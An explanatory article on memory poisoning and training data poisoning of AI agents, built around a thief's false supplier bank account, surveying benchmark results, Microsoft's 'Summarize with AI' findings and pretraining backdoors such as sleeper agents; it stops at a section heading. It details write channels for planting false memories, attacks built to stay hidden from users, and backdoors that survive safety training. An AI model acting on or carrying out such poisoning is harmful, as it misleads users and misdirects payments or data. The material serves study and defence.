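# Memory poisoning and training data poisoning, and what each means for trusting an AI agent

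## Where an agent keeps what it believes, and what poisoning means

Memory poisoning and training data poisoning are two ways of getting an AI agent to act on false or hostile information. An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model selects (opening an email, running a search, making a payment) and puts the results into the model's next input. Many agents also keep records from one session to the next. Memory poisoning means getting a false or hostile entry saved in those records so that it affects later sessions. Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data a developer uses to train the model so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

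Here, an agent "believes" a claim if it will assert the claim or act on it when a task requires that. This definition implies nothing about whether the agent has inner experience.

Suppose an office assistant, an agent that reads a company's email and prepares its payments, receives a false claim that a supplier has moved to a new bank account, which actually belongs to a thief. In memory poisoning, the claim arrives in an email, the assistant saves it as a note, and three weeks later it uses the note to fill in a payment. In training data poisoning, the company has trained the model further on its own business documents, some of which gave the thief's account as the supplier's. When someone asks the assistant to pay the supplier, it produces the thief's account number without any email or note. Suppliers do change banks, so the wording of the claim doesn't show that it is false.

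Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes one memory shared by the company's chat product and Claude Cowork, its assistant for delegated office tasks. Claude adds to that memory during a conversation, so a user who mentions that a deadline has moved does not have to ask it to remember.

### Three places a claim can sit

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well, and the model picks up a good deal of factual knowledge in the process, without anyone entering facts as sentences. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the language model BART the words "The Sun" and no reference material. It completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, which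 was therefore stored somewhere in its 400 million parameters. They noted that such a model cannot easily expand or revise this stored knowledge and gives little insight into where a prediction came from.

Lewis and colleagues supplemented the model's weights with a second source of knowledge that people could read. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, searched the passages for each question, and joined the best matches to the question before the model answered. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the searchable text "non-parametric memory", and the technique became known as retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval-augmented agent likewise looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input before answering or acting. Anyone who maintains the text can correct it without retraining the model. However, a lookup does not guarantee that the answer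 came from the text. On one set of questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8 per cent correctly.

A memory store is a collection of records that the agent saves in one session and can read back in later ones. An agent that uses one is also retrieval-augmented, but it retrieves records that it, or a program monitoring it, wrote from material encountered during work, whereas BART retrieved passages written by Wikipedia's editors. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents into factual memory (preferences, policies, facts about the user's world), experience memory (past actions and how they turned out) and procedural memory (routines that the agent can load and follow). The supplier's account number is a factual entry, and a saved routine for paying invoices would be a procedural one.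 Dash and colleagues consider procedural entries the more dangerous target because they directly govern what the agent does.

An agent also draws on its context, the text now in front of the model: the developer's instructions, the user's request, attached documents, the results of searches and other tools, and anything the agent has retrieved. The context is temporary. According to Anthropic, each session of its programming agent, Claude Code, starts with an empty context, and only saved files and notes carry knowledge across sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer context improves recall within a session but does not by itself retain anything for the next one.

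The context also mixes instructions with data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's published terminology, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for the two. The manager's request to pay the supplier and the stranger's email about the supplier's bank both reach the model as text in one input.

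A false claim is easier to find in the store than in the weights, mainly because of how it reaches the answer. An entry in an ordinary text store has no effect until the agent retrieves it into the context, and at that point a log can record it and a person can read it. A claim in the weights can affect the answer without first appearing as text.

Knowledge can, however, move from the store into the weights. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which a language model first reads retrieved evidence offline, as a teacher. Training then fits an added set of parameters so that the same model, without the evidence, makes predictions closer to the teacher's. The aim is to save the work of looking things up. A false claim in the evidence could presumably end up in those parameters too, where nobody could read it by opening a file. Some memory stores do not hold text either. Lin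 and colleagues mention a design that records each update in a matrix of numbers, where correcting a fact requires evidence about which updates produced it.

### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the life of a memory in two lines. The first covers the session in which the agent writes it:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory store at the start of the session. U = (q, d) is the user's input, made up of a request q and any document d that the user attaches or links to. W is the memory writer, the part of the system that selects what to keep. It takes M as well as U because what is already stored can affect what it adds. The sign ∪ means "together with", so M', the store afterwards, contains everything in M plus whatever W produced.

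The second line covers a later session:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input. R is the retrieval mechanism, which searches the updated store M' for entries relevant to U'. G is the language model, which generates the response y from U' and the retrieved entries.

In the memory version of the supplier story, q is a request to summarise the morning's correspondence and d is the email about the bank account. W turns the email into a note giving the new account number. Three weeks later, when the email is no longer in the context, U' is a request to pay the supplier's invoice. R finds the note because it concerns the same supplier, and y is a payment order to the thief. The attack would have failed if W had not written the note, R had not retrieved it, or G had flagged the account number.

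In some products, the writer W is the model itself, which decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In others, it is a separate program that extracts what seems worth keeping from the conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an arrangement of the first kind. Before starting a task, the model requests a list of memory files from the developer's application. It then requests the files that look relevant, and their contents enter the context. During the task, the model can also request that the application save new material for next time.

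The formula is a simplification, because the union sign only adds entries, while the model can also use that tool to edit, rename and delete files. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a general update step that can extract, link or merge entries. This step works on the record of the whole session, including material that the agent fetched with its own tools. If the agent only adds entries, the supplier's old account number and the new one both remain in M', and a search that returns both exposes the conflict. If the agent overwrites the old number, the true entry is lost and a search no longer shows a conflict.

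In training data poisoning, the error is in G, so emptying the memory store does not remove it. M' may contain nothing false, and R may return nothing.

### What counts as poisoning

The word "poisoning" has an older, narrower meaning. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning attack" only for interference with a model during training. They call it data poisoning when the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning when the adversary tampers with the training process or the model's parameters. Read strictly, this definition excludes attacks on an agent's notes, because the agent writes them after training. Researchers on agents have extended the term to cover these attacks, and so has MITRE, the American research organisation whose ATLAS catalogue lists known techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Memory* entry describes adversaries who manipulate a model's memory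 so that the change persists into future chat sessions.

People who use the term "memory poisoning" disagree about when an attack has succeeded. Dash and colleagues count it as successful once the store contains the attacker's target text or a paraphrase of it. Pulipaka and colleagues also require the agent to retrieve the entry in a later conversation and behave as the attacker intended. The thief's attack would therefore meet the first definition when the assistant saves the note, but would not meet the second until the payment order goes out.

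A backdoor is trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from computer vision, in which a small square of white pixels makes a poisoned model assign whatever label the attacker chose. Training data poisoning does not always create a backdoor. The training version of the supplier story has no trigger so far, because the model gives the wrong account to anybody who asks, and an accountant who asked would notice. The model would have a backdoor if it gave the correct account in every ordinary conversation and the thief's account only when the invoice carried a certain reference code. Asking it about the supplier's bank details would then not reveal the backdoor unless the question included the code.

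A poisoned note can also lie dormant, since it has no effect until a request retrieves it. Some writers call this a backdoor too, but the mechanisms differ enough to justify separate names. Here the cue works through a search of stored records, which someone can inspect, and the model's weights don't change.

### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack closest to memory poisoning, and the two often occur together. Prompt injection exploits systems that mix untrusted text with a prompt from someone they should obey, such as the application's developer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or file that the agent will read. An email that tricked the office assistant into paying the thief on the spot would be an example. If the assistant saved nothing, the email's influence would end with the session.

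Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice. Dash and colleagues compare the effort required of the attacker, who must get a prompt injection into the context every time but needs only one successful write to poison memory. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by OWASP, a security organisation that lists common software risks, also attributes the problem to persistence, because the system keeps treating the material as legitimate guidance long after the model first processed it.

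Memory poisoning often happens through prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this for advertising, using instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. But a false statement can also poison memory without any instruction. The supplier email could consist of one polite, false sentence, and an assistant that saves useful business facts would have reason to save it. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss this sentence because it contains no command.

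A long-running conversation is a case in between. If a user returns to it for weeks, hostile text near the top stays in the context throughout. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry lists this separately from memory poisoning, which makes sense because starting a new conversation removes the hostile text but not a note saved to memory.

### Three questions of trust

Whether an agent should trust a stored claim depends on the evidence for it, and the agent's own behaviour is a poor guide to that. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, and notes that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting it. The note about the bank account will influence the payment whoever sent the email. How far it supports the payment depends on its provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what it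 passed through on the way. If the note gives an account number but omits that it came from an unverified email, the agent lacks the information it needs to judge the number. Belief revision theory, the formal study of how a reasoner should change its mind, applies fairly naturally here because the agent has a separate claim to weigh, suspend or withdraw. When the number comes from poisoned training data instead, the agent has no separate claim to examine, only its own inclination to answer with that number.

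The office assistant may reason correctly from a bad note, and it may have paid every other supplier without error for a year. A person deciding whether to trust it can learn little from that record about the one entry an attacker chose. Wang and colleagues stress that even a correct final answer does not show what evidence the agent used. A person can also check more when the poison is in memory than when it is in the weights. Users of Anthropic's shared memory can read, correct or delete each saved file, but nobody can look up the supplier in a model's weights.

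Another agent has less information than either. Suppose the company's payments agent asks the office assistant for the supplier's account and receives a sentence that states the number without mentioning the doubtful email it came from. This is provenance laundering, in which a claim gains authority because summarising or relaying it hides its untrusted origin. It doesn't require an attacker at the relaying stage. Lin and colleagues note that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. The payments agent may then save the number in its own store, or in one that the whole company shares.

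Asking another agent for a second opinion helps only if its information comes from a different source. In the memory version, an assistant with a separate store might still have the old account number and expose the discrepancy. In the training version, every assistant that runs on the same model has the same weights, so ten of them agreeing on the thief's account would be no better evidence than one of them giving it.

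## How a false claim gets into an agent's memory and changes what it does later

For the thief's email to redirect a payment, the office assistant has to save the false account number, retrieve it when an invoice arrives, and act on it. Researchers have measured how often each step happens, and the rates vary widely between steps and between agents. An agent may save almost everything an attacker sends but retrieve little of it later, or it may retrieve a poisoned entry and still finish its task correctly.

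The first attacks of this kind assumed more access than a stranger who can only send email would have. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, begin their account with PoisonedRAG, which used a small number of planted documents to control the answers of a system that searches a fixed collection. AgentPoison applied the idea to an agent's memory, but assumed that the attacker could write directly to the database. MINJA removed that assumption by planting records through conversation with the agent, though each target question needed its own poisoned text. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that an outsider would need the user's login to converse with someone's personal assistant. Wang and colleagues object that these attacks assume memory keeps whatever it receives, while current systems extract what seems important and reword it. That filtering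 is not much of a safeguard, since Wang and colleagues designed an attack that survives it.

More recent attacks mostly require only that the agent read something the attacker wrote.

### Four routes into the store

Dash and colleagues classify memory writes by what sets them off and what determines their content. They find four channels.

The simplest way to get a false claim into an agent's memory is to put an instruction to remember it in a web page or email. The agent then saves the claim as given. It can mistake this instruction for the user's because both reach the model in one input. In one variant, the agent saves the claim only after the user gives an everyday reply of agreement, so the save appears to follow from the user's own words.

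The second channel is a standing save policy. The system prompt, which contains the developer's permanent instructions to the model, often tells the agent to keep anything relevant or important, and the agent applies that vague rule to each piece of incoming content. The supplier email would enter memory this way, and so can an invented record of a past task that supposedly went well.

Compaction is the third way a false claim can get into memory. When a conversation nears the limit on how much text the model can take in, or when a session ends, the agent condenses the history into notes. The instructions for this step usually don't tell it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so a stranger's claim and the user's request go into the same summary. A claim that appears in several documents looks important, so it is more likely to end up in the notes. An attacker can also affect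 when compaction happens, because incoming text counts towards the limit.

In the fourth channel, the agent may write itself a reusable routine after it handles an unfamiliar task, recovers from an error or accepts a correction. If an attacker added a step to the original task, the routine can include that step. Some agents also revise their routines after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions build on the bad step. Suppose the office assistant wrote a routine for paying invoices that began by taking the account number from the supplier's latest email. The thief would not need to plant a false account number in the assistant's memory, because a fake supplier email could provide one.

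An agent can learn a bad routine even from true records. In some of the tests in *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), every experience given to the agent was genuine, and the researchers changed only which experiences it kept or the order in which it condensed them into memory. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose correctly with no memory and with properly formed memory, but made the attacker's preferred choice with the manipulated memory. Across six models answering multiple-choice questions, changing the selection succeeded in 52 to 84 per cent of eligible cases, and changing the order succeeded in 37 to 95 per cent.

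For example, an assistant might pay many small invoices without phoning the supplier but phone about every large one. If it keeps only the small cases, it may conclude that calls are unnecessary, even though each record it learned from is accurate. On the selection tests, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the right choice 29 per cent of the time with the skewed selection and 96 per cent with the full set of experiences. Pan and colleagues set the selection and order themselves, so their figures show how sensitive memory formation is, but not how easily an outsider could control it.

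### One model, two agents

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases to measure the four channels. It covers six kinds of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running code. In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task on material that contains the attacker's text. A separate language model then checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent receives a related request, and the judging model checks whether the agent's response reflects the instruction.

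The researchers tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default settings. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences in the results come from the agents' design. The attack success rate, meaning the share of cases in which the attacker's text reached the memory store, averaged 34 per cent on OpenClaw and 67 per cent on Hermes. The table's columns for changed behaviour cover only the cases in which the text reached the store.

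| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: written (%) | OpenClaw: behaviour changed (%) | Hermes: written (%) | Hermes: behaviour changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Explicit instruction | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| Command that waits for the user's agreement | Explicit instruction | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| Plausible false fact | Save policy | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
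| Invented past success | Save policy | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| Bad step in a routine | Experience to procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58 | 62 |
| Average | | 34 | 17 | 67 | 65 |

Hermes writes hostile material to memory more often than OpenClaw, mostly because its save policy is more permissive and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile material easily reaches. Hermes also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is in the model's context whatever the user asks. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search.

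Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives the overall rate at which hostile text changes the agent's later behaviour, which is about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on Hermes. For a plausible false fact, like the one in the supplier email, the figures are about 0.5 per cent and 27 per cent. The features that made Hermes easier to poison also help an agent remember its user's business, so a developer can't remove them without making the agent worse at that.

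The exact numbers depend on the set-up. Dash and colleagues used one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, they put the hostile text in a block labelled as external data and told the model to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent may receive no such warning.

### Memories that lie dormant

The benchmark's figure for changed behaviour combines two steps, finding the entry and acting on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps separately on six more recent models. They studied false memories about the user that stay inactive until their subject comes up in a later conversation.

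The researchers first paired each of 700 documents, including legal filings, patents and program code, with a false memory to plant. Of these memories, 500 were meant to change what an assistant would say, such as making it prefer one brand, and 200 were meant to change what it would do with its tools. The researchers used the same attack text for all of them. They counted a memory as planted only if the saved version kept the attacker's meaning.

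When the model saved its own memories, the write rate for the conversational group ranged from 64 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent on GPT-5.5. For memories about tool use, it ranged from 6.5 per cent on Sonnet 4.6 to 97 per cent on GPT-5.4. The rates were mostly lower when a separate program, called a memory manager, decided what to save. The manager saw the user's request and the model's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply first. Success also depended heavily on which manager was used. In a smaller test across all six assistants, 24 per cent of attacks succeeded with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager and 64 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

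To test the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues placed poisoned memories among harmless ones and started new conversations. This gave every model the same number of tests, including models that had rarely saved the false memory. The system retrieved the poisoned memory 90 to 98 per cent of the time when the new request was about the same subject, and 3 to 18 per cent of the time when it was about something else.

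Once a related memory was in the model's context, it influenced conversation in 42 to 85 per cent of tests and tool use in 60 to 89 per cent. The abstract and the results table show that the 60 to 89 per cent figure is the rate of use after retrieval, although the paper's introduction gives it as a retrieval rate. The retrieval rate in those tests was 94 to 98 per cent.

Pulipaka and colleagues then combined the three steps. For requests related to the poisoned memory, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of conversational cases and 3 to 66 per cent of cases involving tools. For unrelated requests, it succeeded in 5 per cent or less. A user could therefore work with a poisoned assistant for weeks and notice nothing odd until the relevant subject came up.

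Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to poison because it rarely saved the memories about tool use. But when one of those memories was already stored and the system retrieved it, Sonnet acted on it in 60 per cent of the tests with related requests. Sonnet was less cautious about using saved memories than about saving them, which matters for an agent whose notes come from a different program or from an older model that was less selective about what it saved.

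The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results confirm that the weakness exists in real products, but they do not show how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

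### Why a retrieved entry often changes nothing

An agent may work for months, so one follow-up conversation is a short test. Yang and colleagues therefore built MemoryDojo from 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions each, in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker's text normally appeared once, in a tool result during the first session, and the attacker did nothing after that. In the banking tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to transfer a small amount to a particular account, and in the travel tasks, to recommend a particular hotel.

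The table shows results for five memory systems on sequences that stay within one kind of work. The tests used GPT-5.6 Luna and a hostile text that had not yet been refined.

| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Text stored (%) | Later sessions that retrieved it (%) | Later sessions that met the attacker's goal (%) | Retrievals that met the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99 | 90 | 21 | 23 |
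| Graphiti | Entities and the relations between them | 98 | 33 | 8 | 23 |
| Letta | A core that is always visible, plus searchable records | 99 | 65 | 15 | 24 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61 | 57 | 8 | 14 |
| Memora | Facts linked to the episodes they came from | 98 | 86 | 20 | 24 |

Studies define "retrieval success rate" and "attack success rate" differently, so comparing their figures without checking the definitions would be a mistake. Yang and colleagues use "retrieval success rate" for the share of all later sessions in which memory returned some of the attacker's text, even if the original write had failed. Dash and colleagues use the same phrase for changed behaviour after a successful write. The retrieval rate in Pulipaka and colleagues covers only memories already in the store and doesn't measure what the model did with them. In MemoryDojo, "attack success rate" is how often the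 agent carried out the attacker's goal in the session in which it first read the text, before memory played any part.

The table shows that the text was lost at two points. Graphiti stored it in almost every run but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run that the researchers examined, the stored record contained the hostile text word for word. But Graphiti's search returns facts about relations between entities, and the facts it returned did not include the text.

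Attacks fail more often after retrieval than before it. In four of the systems, only about a quarter of retrievals led to the attacker's goal. This is probably partly because a retrieval counts even if it returns only a fragment of the hostile text, which may not be enough to act on. An agent asked to find a file also has little reason to transfer money, and in sequences that mixed several kinds of work, agents acted on retrieved text less often when the task was of a different kind from the one the attacker had targeted. The much higher rates of use that Pulipaka and colleagues report come from requests chosen to match the memory's subject.

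The wording of a poisoned entry also affects whether the agent acts on it. Yang and colleagues refined the hostile text separately for each memory system, without using the benchmark's own tasks. On Letta, retrieval rose only from 65 to 72 per cent of later sessions, but the share of retrievals that met the attacker's goal rose from 24 to 64 per cent. The results also depend on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the refined text in every later session, but the agent met the attacker's goal in only 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it did so in 46 per cent, despite less frequent retrieval. A low rate of harm may therefore mean only that the current model is less likely to act on poisoned entries, and the rate could rise when a developer replaces the model but keeps the memory store.

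### How poison copies itself, and how ordinary history dilutes it

A poisoned entry can lead to new poisoned entries. If the agent retrieves it and acts on it, the record of that session may describe the action, and the memory system may save that description as a new entry. Yang and colleagues tracked this by labelling the entries written in the first session and checking whether later retrievals returned those entries, newer ones containing the poison, or both. They left retrieved memories out of the session records, so the system could not create copies just by saving its own search results.

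Copies appeared in all five systems. Between 18 and 40 per cent of poisoned retrievals included at least one newer entry when the text was unrefined, compared with 37 to 63 per cent when it was refined. Retrievals generally returned both the original and a copy more often than a copy alone.

In the supplier case, the assistant might save a note after its first payment to the thief, recording that it had paid the invoice to the new account. A later search would then return two entries that agree, one giving the account number and the other showing that the assistant had used it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make a hostile instruction look like an established requirement. But the second entry is not evidence for the first, because both come from the same email. Someone who deletes the first entry may also miss the second.

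A memory system can also retrieve poisoned text through links between entries. In one run with Memora, a search returned twelve facts, none of them the poisoned record. The system then added the episodes linked to those facts, and one episode contained the attacker's text.

Most of these tests began with an empty memory, unlike that of an assistant that has worked for someone for a year. Yang and colleagues loaded 31 of their mixed sequences with harmless conversations before the attack, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages each. Four of the five systems still stored the hostile text in more than 95 per cent of runs, but retrieval fell sharply because the poisoned entry now competed with many others. On A-MEM and Memora, the retrieval rate dropped by more than 30 percentage points, while the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal stayed at slightly over 10 per cent.

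The added history changed Letta's results most. Without it, Letta retrieved the poison in 56 per cent of later sessions in the mixed sequences, and the attack was about as effective after 30 sessions as at the start, probably because Letta supplies its core memory every time. With the history, retrieval fell to 8 per cent, and no later session met the attacker's goal. The researchers think the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material.

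Dilution gives limited protection to a user who needs every payment to be correct. With the added history, Memora met the attacker's goal in only 5 per cent of later sessions, but those sessions were spread across 45 per cent of the runs, and a thief needs only one of them. Dilution would also do little to stop the agent from retrieving a specific entry about a supplier when the user asks to pay that supplier, since few other memories would match the request so closely.

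### From the laboratory to the inbox

Torres and colleagues tested an attack very similar to the one in the supplier story. An email says that a colleague's address has changed, the agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, attacks of this general type left the hostile content in memory in about 98 per cent of trials. In about 60 per cent of trials, the agent retrieved the poisoned memory and its behaviour changed as a result.

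A user who sees the assistant save a strange fact can object, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, added secrecy as a condition for a successful attack. In their attack, MemGhost, the attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback from the agent. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of the attempt, and later behaves as the attacker intended. They tested it in a laboratory on real agent software connected to a working mail server, and targeted no members of the public.

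The experiment covered 56 cases in two modes. In the background mode, the agent checks the inbox on a schedule and notifies the user only if a set condition holds. In the foreground mode, the user asks it to check and reads the reply. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the whole attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of background cases and 75 per cent of foreground cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's agent software, the figures were 71 and 48 per cent.

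These rates are far higher than those Dash and colleagues measured on OpenClaw, and several differences could explain why. The models were different, and Zhang and colleagues had trained a separate model to write the attack emails. That training favoured writes to files that the agent loads in every session, so the agent doesn't need to search for the false memory. They had also tested 200 false memories by placing each one directly in OpenClaw's store, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. Their result shows what a well-prepared attacker can achieve with a memory already known to work.

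With MiniMax-M2.5 in the foreground mode, the agent saved the false memory in 98 per cent of cases, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21 per cent because the model tended to include its working notes in the reply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained to work quietly make such an attack easier to hide.

The researchers also added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack's complete success rate fell from 75 to 2 per cent. The agent still saved the false memory in 68 per cent of cases, so the added sentence mostly exposed the false memory without stopping the agent from saving it. The user would then have to read the report and remove the entry.

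The advertisers behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons targeted ordinary users' assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence what the assistants remembered. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

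Clicking one of the buttons opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including the instruction to remember the company. Unlike the supplier email, this method puts the hostile text in the user's request (q in the memory formula) rather than in the attached document (d). An agent that has learned to ignore commands in documents would still treat this one as coming from its user.

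Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded or harmed anyone. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. It traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, such as CiteMET, whose makers advertised them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. According to *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* (de Wet, 2026), the person behind CiteMET said the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

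Many of the sites that advertisers promote through entries in an assistant's memory have comment sections. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has saved such a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there.

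## How poisoned training data changes a model

Comments that strangers post on web pages can also end up in a model's training data, and so affect an agent that never saves or retrieves them.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

The training program has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage from the training data, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. It does the same with poisoned documents. Suppose several hundred documents contain an odd invoice code followed by a thief's account number. Training on each one makes the model slightly more likely to produce that number after that code.

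Over the whole collection, training reduces a total error:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(x, θ) over clean documents + Σ ℓ(x, θ) over poisoned documents

θ stands for the weights, and ℓ(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on document x. If the code appears only in the poisoned documents, the clean ones contain no examples of what should follow it. Adding a million clean documents makes the first sum larger but adds nothing that contradicts the attacker. Clean text can still weaken the association indirectly, because all the documents adjust the same weights. It also teaches the model how to behave when the code is absent, which helps to keep the backdoor hidden.

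### Who can reach each stage of training

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples of the conversations or tasks the model should handle, and preference training uses judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of reaching pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that chance for public comments. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced the comments with test text in stored copies, without posting anything on live sites. The test text survived conversion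 to plain text in 72 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters that remove unsuitable material. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to start with roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section, to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. The estimate depends on one published set of filters, and companies' own filters may be stricter.

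Attackers could also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that such edits could alter up to 0.27 per cent of one public pretraining collection.

Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach, but developers often get it from outside. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who supply poisoned examples to the developer, publish an already poisoned model for the developer to build on, or put prompt injections on their own websites. The website attack works when a developer lets a strong agent perform tasks on websites, records what it does, and fine-tunes a cheaper model on the recordings. If an injection leads the strong agent to take a harmful action, the recording of that action becomes a training example, and the injection can then affect every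 user of the new model. In the paper's tests, a small number of poisoned recordings made agents send confidential user data to the attacker with a success rate of over 80 per cent.

Ordinary users can influence preference data if a developer trains on their votes. They can't write the model's answers, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can prompt the model so that it sometimes makes a false claim, then vote for the answers that contain it. To test the best case for an attacker, the researchers first placed poisoned examples directly in the data. With 10 per cent of 2,000 examples poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93 per cent of answers to open questions. A real user has less control over the data, and other users' votes would make up most of it.

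### Early evidence that poison survives clean training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the effect to last through post-training, for which the developer may use carefully chosen data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data to give models backdoors, which later safety training did not remove. However, they added the backdoors after pretraining, and an attacker would need far more access to do that than to post text on the web.

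Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data later that year. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then post-trained them on clean data. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived the post-training, as did one that made it repeat its private instructions. An attack with no trigger also survived, and made the model favour a product or a false fact regardless of who asked. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. The gibberish attack was the most durable and still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned.

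### A near-constant number of documents

If an attacker has to control a fixed share of the data, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The amount of clean text grew with model size, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

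Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size. For the model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

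The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch languages with a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the curve they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows. They caution that other curves could fit the data.

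Souly and colleagues chose two simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because they could measure them without first turning the model into an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small simulation of post-training, they trained the language-switching model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened it, though slowly. They did not determine whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more poisoned documents.

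### A backdoor that makes an agent act

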